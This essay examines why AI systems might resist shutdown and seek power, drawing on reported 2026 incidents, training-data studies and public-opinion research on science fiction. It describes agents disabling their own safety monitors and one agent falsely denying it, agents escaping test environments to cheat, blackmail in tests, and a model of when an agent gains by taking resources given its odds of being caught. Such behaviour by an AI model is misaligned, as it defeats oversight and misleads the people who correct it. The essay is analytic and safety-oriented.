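OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It said it had run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers, and later found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. This is reassuring about the product, but it also means that the behavior came from the model itself and people had to restrain it. Critics of the classic arguments might not have expected that from a system trained largely on human text.

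More than one company has had this problem. According to The Decoder, METR says Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had assessed the internal agents of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. As summarized in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, it concluded that agents could plausibly start a small operation outside their company's control, but could not make it withstand a determined effort to shut it down. In the stories, the outcome depends on whether the AI can withstand such an effort.

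### Weakening the monitor

METR also keeps a public list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of these incidents, an agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it, but METR knew of no incident in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases that come closer to that.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on October 3, an agent repairing a testing system switched off alerts to the security team. Three days later, OpenAI found that another agent had removed its monitor while copying code from a different project. The agent then told the programmer that it had not removed the monitor.

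Two OpenAI agents disabled their own monitoring, which HAL or Skynet would also do, as an agent would with almost any goal that its makers might object to. But the first agent had an earlier instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat system, and seems to have applied it to the monitoring alerts. The second was trying to make its program match a model version that had no monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company suggests this could be "benign" over-persistence, but admits that it has no "satisfying explanation". Both agents had considered whether to leave the monitoring in place.

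The false denial is harder to explain as an overzealous reading of instructions. It might be a lie to avoid trouble, but language models also make mistakes about what they have done. Researchers could test whether agents try to escape oversight by giving them many similar jobs in which they could remove either a monitor or some other component that was equally in the way. An agent trying to escape oversight would remove the monitor more often, especially when it had something to hide. OpenAI says it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

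These cases and the July attack all involved persistent agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day after the company discovered the intrusion into its own computers, describes another model it had trained for long tasks. OpenAI had paused access to that model because persistence gave the model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Developers want agents that keep trying when something blocks them, but such agents can treat a test that can't be passed, a shutdown notice or a safety monitor as something to get around.

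### A proof and no takeover

Minsky's example of a machine that consumes the Earth to prove the Riemann hypothesis has now been tested, in a way. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Claude did not take over any power stations to find the proof, which ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and further computer checks in Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed it.

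The proof refutes one of the example's assumptions, that such a problem might need a planet's worth of computers. It is also evidence against the view that an AI this good at mathematics would already be grabbing resources routinely. The task had an end, and Alpöge, a mathematician, guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as he put it in a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude also had little to gain from the endless recounting that worried Bostrom, because the mechanical check left so little doubt.

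A simple model shows why the same kind of system might behave well here and badly on ExploitGym. Suppose that an agent cares only about finishing its task. It succeeds with probability p if it uses what it has been given, and with probability r if it takes more. There is a chance d that someone catches it taking more and stops it, in which case it fails. Taking more is the better choice when

(1 − d)r > p, which means d < 1 − p/r

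If p is 90% and r is 95%, the agent should take more only if the chance of getting caught is below about 5%. If the task is nearly hopeless, with p at 0.1% and r at 1%, it should take more unless that chance is above 90%. These figures are invented, but they fit the pattern that an agent has little reason to look for more computers when it can solve the problem with the ones available, and a strong reason when the problem is impossible. If the Riemann hypothesis had been unprovable, Alpöge's experience would have been a better test of Minsky's idea.

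Bostrom's claim is about agents for which d is close to zero because nobody can stop them. Nothing suggests that Claude was in that position, so people who accept the claim and people who reject it would both have predicted an uneventful proof, and it should not change either group's view much. Critics can fairly complain that this reasoning protects the claim from almost any evidence of good behavior. But if agents that were failing at their tasks kept leaving extra resources alone, even when they clearly could take them without getting caught, that would be real evidence against convergence in systems trained as they were. The Hugging Face agents were failing and took extra resources when they had the opportunity.

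### Did the models learn it from us?

The models in these tests were trained on a large part of the internet, including plot summaries of The Terminator and arguments about whether AI will resist shutdown. So when one resists shutdown, it may be reasoning that it has to stay on to finish the job, or it may be continuing a familiar plot in which the AI fights back.

The second possibility is called "self-fulfilling misalignment", a name from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner, who had earlier proved the theorems about power-seeking. A language model learns to predict text. When a developer asks it to respond as an AI assistant, it draws on what it has learned about how AIs behave, and if most of the AIs in its training text scheme, the assistant may too. Something similar happens in Branwen's 2022 story, where an AI reads about Clippy and begins to act like it.

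Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training language models from scratch on different collections of text. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including stories about characters such as HAL, which removed about 9% of the text. Two more got the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, showing AIs in difficult situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots.

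The models then answered thousands of two-option questions. The bad option always offered something useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. One question came from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor. The second column below covers questions on topics the synthetic documents had not addressed.

| Training text | Bad choices, topics in the added documents | Bad choices, other topics |
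|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

So training on text about AI did make these models behave worse. Filtering out that text removed about 31% of the bad choices in the first column and 45% in the second. Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. After the kind of further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose badly less often than the ordinary one (9% of the time, compared with 34%).

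The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than it looks. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% may reflect guessing as much as a preference for harmful answers. The extra bad examples had no effect on other topics, and after further training, the model that had seen them did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that their models are small, that they trained only one of each kind, and that picking an answer is much simpler than acting. Because the filter and the added documents mixed fiction with other writing, we can't tell from the study how much of the effect comes from novels and films and how much from serious writing by people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

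*Story Imprinting* (2026) better isolates the effect of stories, although its stories are short, artificial and about people. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 of them, including 100 in which a helpful character responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The model then gave subtly harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users, and never to polite ones. When all the training stories were harmless, it did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. The model also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it, such as helpful ones, than from dismissive ones.

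If that holds for stories about machines, the Terminator may be a less harmful influence than its critics fear, because it has little in common with a chatbot. HAL would be a worse influence, because it is courteous and competent until the crew threatens it. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have compared their effects. The experiment also suggests that filtering out fictional AIs would not be enough, because a model can learn from any thriller that a cornered character who knows a secret will use it.

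### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic has blamed fiction for the blackmail more directly than any other company. It traced the behavior mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 2025 test and what had changed since. Anthropic's researchers think the model most likely learned the behavior from science fiction.

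To stop the blackmail, Anthropic trained newer models on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably under stress, according to The Jerusalem Post. Explaining the principles as well as giving examples worked better than giving examples alone. Since Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's models have not blackmailed anyone in these tests.

That is a good result, but it doesn't establish what caused the blackmail, because stories about good AIs might suppress it wherever the model got the idea. A perfect score also means less when the test is well known and the developer has trained on similar dilemmas. The 84% figure is better evidence for Anthropic's explanation, because an agent reasoning only about its goal had no need to blackmail anyone to stop a successor that shared that goal.

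### Telling imitation from reasoning

The two explanations predict different behavior. A model that reasons from its goal should resist a shutdown that would leave its work unfinished and accept one after the work is done. A model that imitates stories should respond to the drama of the situation, resisting an executive with a guilty secret more than a routine maintenance notice, even when the shutdown would not hinder its goal. An experiment could vary the drama and the shutdown's effect on the goal separately. By this standard, the Summit Bridge test looks more like imitation and Palisade's more like reasoning, though the tests used different models and neither was designed to make this comparison.

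A third possibility, which fits the Hugging Face attack best, is that an agent picks up the behavior as a habit during training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe beyond the limits of the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training then rewarded them. An agent could acquire such a habit without reading any stories or working out each time why access and information are useful. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's instrumental goals become ingrained in much the same way. Instrumental convergence would still explain the habit, because training would have reinforced it for helping with so many different tasks.

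The most informative experiment would take a capable model that had never read about dangerous AI and reward it for finishing long tasks, including some it could not finish honestly. If it still began to collect credentials and avoid shutdown, stories could not be the main cause. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues built comes closest, but it is too small to work as an agent, and no one appears to have done this with a large one. Filtering would also have to remove text about the many human characters who gather money and allies before they act, which would leave the model knowing very little about people.

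## How does science fiction enter the public's thinking about AI?

Many people met fictional AIs long before they knowingly used a real one. Researchers can't remove those stories from people's memories to see what changes, as Tice and colleagues did with a language model's training text. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. About 40% said they had learned about AI from movies or TV shows, nearly as many as from TV reports (42%) or social media (45%). Only 13% mentioned using products that contained AI. One American asked whether nobody else watched science fiction, where AI "ALWAYS ends badly".

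A film can leave someone with a fear, an image, a word such as "Skynet", or an argument about why a machine would act as it does. Most of the research has been on whether films leave people afraid.

### Cultivation and transportation

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to media portrayals makes people think the real world is more like those portrayals. The communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed it in 1976 to describe the effects of American television. Television drama contains far more violence than most viewers ever meet, and they found that heavy viewers gave higher estimates of their own risk of violence than light viewers did. In their theory, the effect builds up over years and does not depend on any one program. Later researchers applied the theory to single genres. On this view, someone who watches a lot of science fiction will come to expect real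 AIs to behave like the ones on screen.

Transportation is the degree to which a reader or viewer is absorbed in a story. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that absorbed people dispute less of what a story implies, so they are more likely to believe it. This could be how cultivation works, with each absorbing film shifting viewers' beliefs a little. If so, people who watch often and become absorbed should hold the views closest to those in the films.

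Cultivation theory's prediction is less clear for AI than for crime, because screen AIs include R2-D2 as well as the Terminator. Films can also pass on only what they contain, and the lessons Noessel drew from them did not include instrumental convergence, so people could watch for years and learn that AIs rebel but not why.

### Small differences between viewers

In May 2015, the Chapman Survey of American Fears asked a nationally representative sample of 1,541 adults how afraid they were of four things, including "artificial intelligence" and robots that make their own decisions. About 26% were afraid or very afraid. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid, but the correlation was only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Fear ran from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.9. If one person's viewing is a standard deviation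 above average and another's is a standard deviation below, their expected fear differs by

2 × 0.06 × 0.9 ≈ 0.11 points

The gap between people with a high school education and those with a bachelor's degree was nearly three times as large. The viewing question also grouped science fiction with fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so a fan of vampire dramas who had never seen a film about a robot would have counted as heavily exposed.

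Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) had better data in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, because they surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that fall. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. How often people watched science fiction predicted neither their support in March nor any change by the fall. Following technology news did predict a change. Support shifted about 0.3 points more in AI's favor among people who followed it most than among those who followed it least.

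Watching science fiction seemed to matter only in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, regular viewers of science fiction had a predicted support score of 2.89 in the fall, compared with 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. But among the regular viewers, those who often talked about technology scored 1.77, and those who never did scored 2.65. So viewing went with more support in one group and less in another. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favorable at the time, made friendly screen AIs seem plausible, while people talking about technology dwelt on the menacing ones. They had predicted only the first result, so their explanation for the second is more of a guess. Together, the combinations explained less than one percentage point of the variation in scores.

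They also asked what first came to mind when people thought about AI. About 11% named something from science fiction, most often Skynet or the Terminator. These people were no less supportive of AI than anyone else, so the first image that comes to mind doesn't necessarily reflect a person's opinion of AI.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). From a list of things AI can do, 624 people chose "replace human jobs" and 228 chose "take over the world". People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to choose "take over the world".

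What people thought of the films seemed to matter more. Nader and colleagues report that people who found AI in entertainment realistic were 1.3 times as likely to believe in a takeover. Their counts give

108 ÷ 455 ≈ 24% of those who found it realistic

33 ÷ 175 ≈ 19% of those who found it unrealistic

The paper describes the difference as statistically significant, but its test may also have included people with no opinion on realism. Based on these four numbers alone, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Even if the link is real, it could run the other way, since someone who already expects a takeover will find films about one more realistic.

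The people who found AI in film and television realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future and less likely to think it would take jobs. This seems to conflict with the idea that believing these portrayals makes people afraid, though the effect may depend on which ones they believed. A majority rated Black Mirror, Her and I, Robot as realistic, but only 35% said the same of the Terminator films. The figure was 44% for 2001: A Space Odyssey, whose computer explains itself much better.

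A later survey tested the same mechanism on technologies that nobody has built yet. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet fit to live on). They measured support from 0 to 4 and science fiction viewing from 0 to 3. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, each step up in viewing went with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming. The most frequent viewers were therefore almost a full point more favorable to mind uploading than the least frequent. This is the largest effect of viewing in any of these surveys, and it is positive, although Black Mirror has shown uploaded minds as prisoners and torture victims.

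For terraforming, transportation accounted for nearly all of the relationship, as the theory predicts. But the researchers asked only people who watched science fiction at least a few times a month how immersed they felt, and gave everyone else a zero. Their measure of transportation therefore partly measured how often people watched, which exaggerates transportation's role.

### Who chooses the films?

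People decide for themselves what to watch, and a taste for technology can affect both their viewing and their opinions. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people love technology. Of these, 60% watch science fiction and 80% support AI. Of the other 700, 20% watch science fiction and 40% support AI. Suppose also that the films change nobody's mind. The share who support AI is then

(180 × 0.8 + 140 × 0.4) ÷ 320 ≈ 63% among viewers

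(120 × 0.8 + 560 × 0.4) ÷ 680 ≈ 47% among everyone else

A survey would find a gap of about 16 points that the films did not cause. If people who feared technology were drawn to films about killer robots, the gap would be reversed. Researchers can adjust for age, education and politics, but seldom for everything that makes someone choose a film. Brewer and colleagues partly addressed this problem by controlling for each person's opinion in March. But people who love technology might still have been more likely than others to warm to AI over the following months, regardless of what they watched.

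The small correlations are weak evidence that science fiction frightens people, and equally weak evidence that it has no influence on them. Surveys can compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch less, but they can find hardly anyone who has had no exposure to it. Kelley and colleagues mention a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people had seen none of several films about AI. If nearly everyone has absorbed the same images, the two groups will look alike even if the films have shaped them all. Opposite effects could also cancel out, with some viewers becoming more afraid and others more hopeful. Experiments that assign films at random avoid the problem that people choose what they watch, but the participants will still have seen other films before.

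We can't learn much about science fiction's influence by asking people directly. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) asked 121 volunteers whether science fiction had influenced their view of AI, and 113 said it had, at least slightly. But the researchers recruited the volunteers partly from online forums about science fiction and AI and partly through their own contacts, and 41 of the volunteers had doctorates. People can also be wrong about where their opinions came from.

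### Sixty students in Budapest

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) compared what people said about science fiction's influence with how they used it. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out (October 2021 to April 2022) and half after (October 2024 to February 2025). The students were 19 to 23 years old, and none was studying a scientific or technical subject or working in IT. Only 15 said they liked science fiction.

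Surveys often don't separate the futures people can imagine from the ones they expect. In their interviews, Vicsek and Pinter first asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one involving AI and robots, however unlikely. They asked separately what the student thought would really happen.

Students easily came up with bad futures, including wars against robots, machine dictatorships, and people with nothing useful left to do. About a third of them at some point named a film and assumed the interviewer would know the rest, and one student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!"

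The good futures were usually short and vague. Students said that healthcare would be better or that robots would do the dishes, and many of their utopias were close to the present with better appliances. They could think of very few films to draw on, apart from Star Wars, Elysium and Her. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think most students were willing to imagine something better but had no story to build on. One student explained the shortage by saying that a world where everyone is happy has less potential for drama, which is close to Bostrom's point about good-story bias.

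Fifty of the 60 interviewees brought up science fiction without prompting. Only eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those had mentioned it themselves earlier in the interview. Those seven may still be right, since a person can use a film to illustrate a belief that came from somewhere else. Asking someone to picture a disastrous future with robots is also likely to make them think of a film. Still, many of the students who referred to science fiction didn't watch it and had picked up the plots from friends, jokes and the internet. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. If that is common, asking people how often they watch science fiction will miss much of its influence.

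The students expected much milder futures than the ones they imagined. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most of the rest thought it contained some truth that filmmakers had, in one student's words, "terribly amplified". They tended to think its disasters were unlikely and 100 to 200 years away. The interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged distant dates, but the students' dates were later still. A few found the films so relentlessly negative that they reacted by becoming more positive about AI.

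By the second round, many students had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. They also said they relied less on films. Some felt that the chatbot's fluency made the films seem more plausible, while others felt that using one had shown them that the films exaggerate. Each round involved different people, which may explain part of the change.

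The sample is small, young, educated and from one city, so the proportions don't describe the public. The second round ended in February 2025, before Anthropic published its blackmail test and well over a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a student who put rogue AI 150 years away might choose another date today.

### When a warning sounds like a film

Vicsek and Pinter infer from these interviews that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. Someone who has learned to treat robot uprisings as exaggeration could ignore a warning about an AI resisting shutdown because it sounds like the plot of Terminator 2.

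Their study makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because they didn't give students a real warning and see whether anyone rejected it. The idea also fits a remark from a focus group on AI in medicine, reported in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*. A participant who had first heard of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films had concluded that it belonged to "a fantasy world". But films can also make people take AI more seriously. *The Acceptability of AI-Driven Resource Signposting to Young People* reports interviews about a mental health app that would use AI to suggest helpful resources, such as web pages. One young person had mixed feelings about AI because of the Entity in *Mission: Impossible*, a program that seizes nuclear arsenals and has little in common with the app.

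Dismissing a danger because it appears in a film is the reverse of the mistake Yudkowsky warned against, and is just as unjustified. Instrumental convergence is easier to dismiss this way than most concerns about AI, such as biased hiring software, because film AIs are famous for trying to stay switched on and gain power.

Vicsek and Pinter want more detailed stories about good futures. They recommend "backcasting", in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to find the steps that would lead there. The academics Chubb and colleagues interviewed wanted more realistic stories instead. Either kind might improve public debate, but neither would necessarily explain why an AI with a harmless goal might resist its makers.

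### The polls of late 2026

Polls suggest that most Americans don't dismiss AI disasters as fantasy. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on September 30, found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a lower figure. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. These two articles are probably about the poll that Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) attributes to Politico.

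These results make it unlikely that most Americans dismiss the danger, though a large minority still might. They are also compatible with what the students said, since someone can be concerned about a danger that seems a century away, or think a risk is moderate and still do nothing about it. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about the scientific advances it may bring.

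Changes in opinion over time are better evidence of the role of films than any single percentage. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Science fiction seems unlikely to have caused the rise, since both groups have presumably seen much the same films, and The Terminator was already nearly 40 years old in 2023. News about AI, or the political argument over the companies that make it, seems a more likely cause. Films may still have supplied what people picture when they answer.

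### Afraid of what, exactly?

Two people can tell a pollster that they are very concerned about human survival for different reasons. One thinks that machines will wake up and hate us, while the other thinks that an AI with an ordinary task might disable its off switch to finish the task. A third person may understand the second argument and be unconcerned because they expect engineers to solve the problem. Fear is therefore a poor measure of whether someone has grasped instrumental convergence. Support for AI and the first image that comes to mind are also poor measures, and none of the surveys above measured understanding more directly.

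Quinnipiac's poll comes closest to asking people why they expect danger. According to the university's summary, Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The first worry is sensible and common in films, but it doesn't involve an AI with goals of its own. Neither does the fear of losing work to AI, which 49% of Americans reported in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

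*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compares how Americans see AI science, climate science and science in general. People's strongest concern about AI was that it would have unintended consequences. Someone can have that concern and still believe that AI's makers mean well, a possibility many films leave out. But "unintended consequences" is a broad term that covers a medicine's side effects and a genie granting a wish too literally, as well as an AI protecting itself in order to finish its work. According to the paper, nobody has yet established whether media exposure causes such views.

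A pollster could separate these ideas with one more question, about an AI that is sorting a library's catalog and learns that the staff plan to switch it off halfway through. People who thought the AI might try to prevent this would then choose a reason: it has become conscious and fears death, it resents the staff, somebody programmed it to fight back, or it can't finish the catalog if it is off. Only the last reason reflects instrumental convergence. Asking the same people about an AI with a different job would show whether they thought the same reason applied there too.

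The closest thing to such an explanation in these studies came from a participant in the focus groups that Nader and colleagues held with University of Texas students and staff before their survey. After watching clips from Terminator 2, the participant said that a real disaster would look quite different. It would come from an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another", which would accidentally ruin the world while trying to optimize some product, and then destroy itself. This is the paperclip story, but it includes the common misreading that the machine is too stupid to know better, and it leaves out self-preservation.

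## Do stories change beliefs when the effect is tested in experiments?

Unlike a survey, an experiment can assign people to a story at random. If the groups are large enough, they will have similar tastes, education and past viewing, so the story is the most likely cause of any later difference between them. Few researchers have done this with stories about AI, so some of the best evidence comes from stories about other subjects.

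### Reminders of familiar films

In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a test of whether science fiction turns people against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of frightening the public with Hollywood images. Young and Carpenter write in Good Authority, a political science website, that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons and about which of several popular films and series they had seen. Half got the film questions first, so that films would be on their minds. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons killer robots.

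Neither the label nor the reminder changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they were asked about films first. Viewing habits were not randomly assigned, as question order was, so heavy viewers might dislike the weapons for reasons unrelated to films. The effect of question order suggests that a reminder works only on people who have seen a lot of science fiction. But an effect that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than one that appears in the whole sample, so researchers should repeat the test. Young and Carpenter conclude that most people who oppose the weapons are worried about the weapons themselves.

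In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some people images of AI from films. The experiment was part of the March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults that Brewer's team also used to study viewing habits. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some then read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it could disrupt lives and end humanity, some read both, and some read neither. Separately, the researchers assigned people to see pictures of Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants, two friendly personal robots, or menacing film AIs, or to see no pictures. The film AIs were a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron from the Avengers films. Everyone then rated their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

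Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful text and 2.41 after the frightening one, and neither differed reliably from the 2.50 among people who read no extra text. The pictures had a detectable effect only in combination with text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful text, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening one.

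That gap of almost half a point probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 averages. Each combination had about 121 people, and individual answers had a standard deviation of about 0.9. Even if the texts and pictures had done nothing, the expected gap between the highest and lowest averages would be about

3.5 × 0.9 ÷ √121 ≈ 0.29 points

where 3.5 is the typical distance, in standard errors, between the extremes of 16 random results. It is some reassurance that the extremes fell on two pairs in which the text and pictures matched. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a picture alone may not tell people what to conclude. Many of them had also seen the Terminator before, and one more look would add little.

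### A full film and a second test

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two entire films. One was *Robot & Frank* (2012), about an aging jewel thief and the robot that looks after him. The other was *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), which is about a time machine and has nothing to do with robots. The students answered questions right after the film and again about two weeks later.

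Students who had watched the robot film reported a clearer idea of what such robots could do for elderly people. The difference was 1.00 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.97 points two weeks later. Their willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher, and later 0.12, which could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the 0.16-point difference is compatible with anything from a drop of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

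Appel and colleagues also report an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that using them fitted their own principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. But only the film was assigned at random. Someone who already liked robots might have answered all three sets of questions favorably, so the evidence for the later steps is only correlational.

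The gain in clarity is the most lasting effect in any of these experiments, but the students were rating their own understanding. Someone could leave Terminator 2 with a very clear but wrong idea of AI. A harder question, which nobody asked the students, was whether they had noticed that the robot in Robot & Frank lies to serve its goal without any urge to survive. It tells Frank that its memory will be wiped if his health gets worse, then admits that it said this to make him cooperate and doesn't care about its memory.

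### What people learned from The Hunger Games

The Hunger Games has no AI in it, but its plot has a fairly definite lesson, so researchers can use it to test whether audiences pick up a story's lesson. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with 272 adults recruited online and about 700 college students. People in the main group read a passage from the novel and watched scenes from the film, in which poor districts rebel against a cruel elite. Everyone then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how far various actions against an unjust government are justified.

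Across the three experiments, people who had seen The Hunger Games gave armed rebellion an average rating of 27, compared with 20 among people who had seen nothing. For violent protest, the averages were 27 and 21. Ratings for civil disobedience hardly changed. Scenes from Divergent, another story of rebellion, had a similar effect in the first experiment. In the second, violent scenes from the Fast and Furious films did not significantly increase support for violence, so the effect does not seem to come from violence on screen alone.

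The third experiment compared the story with real news reports and footage of the 2013–14 protests in Thailand. Support for armed rebellion was 29 in the fiction group, 23 in the news group and 24 in the group that saw nothing. In their summary for Good Authority, Jones and Paris emphasize that the fiction changed attitudes and the news did not. But the gap between the fiction group and the group that saw nothing was not statistically significant, even though the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach because they look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The comparison also isn't quite fair to news, because a novelist can guarantee that a government is evil, while someone watching a report from Bangkok has to decide whether the government is bad enough to justify rebellion.

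Jones and Paris also found that trust in politicians was no lower after The Hunger Games (39 on a scale of 100, compared with 37), although many people expect dark fiction to make audiences distrustful. People seem to have learned the plot's particular lesson rather than a general distrust. If AI films work the same way, their effect depends on what their plots teach.

### Warnings presented as fact

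Many people who work on AI's present-day harms, such as biased software, complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

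Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter 0.42 points less if they happened, but in the third they rated them 0.11 points higher, which could be chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

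This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. It is weaker evidence about governments, which do have fixed budgets and a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that the result does not settle what happens to institutions' agendas and funding.

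*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts. In one part of the study, 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety tests. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about losing control of AI, the topic closest to instrumental convergence. One statement on this topic was that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

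This part of the study only compares people's views before and after they read the articles. The questions about safety tests and loss of control also differed before and after, which may explain some of the change. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more trustworthy. In the rest of the study, 718 people were randomly assigned to read neutral articles about AI that either did or did not describe it in human terms, for example by saying that models "think". The wording made little or no difference to their views.

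### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with objections collected from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's opinions before and after the event, using matched surveys from 89 of the roughly 180 people who came.

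Survey participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies continued largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move by a whole band. Most people (54 of 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

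The mean rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 people who said they had heard a little about the subject before, by 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount, and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 points among ten self-described experts, but only two of them changed their answer, and ten people are too few to say much about experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a separate reading experiment with experts.

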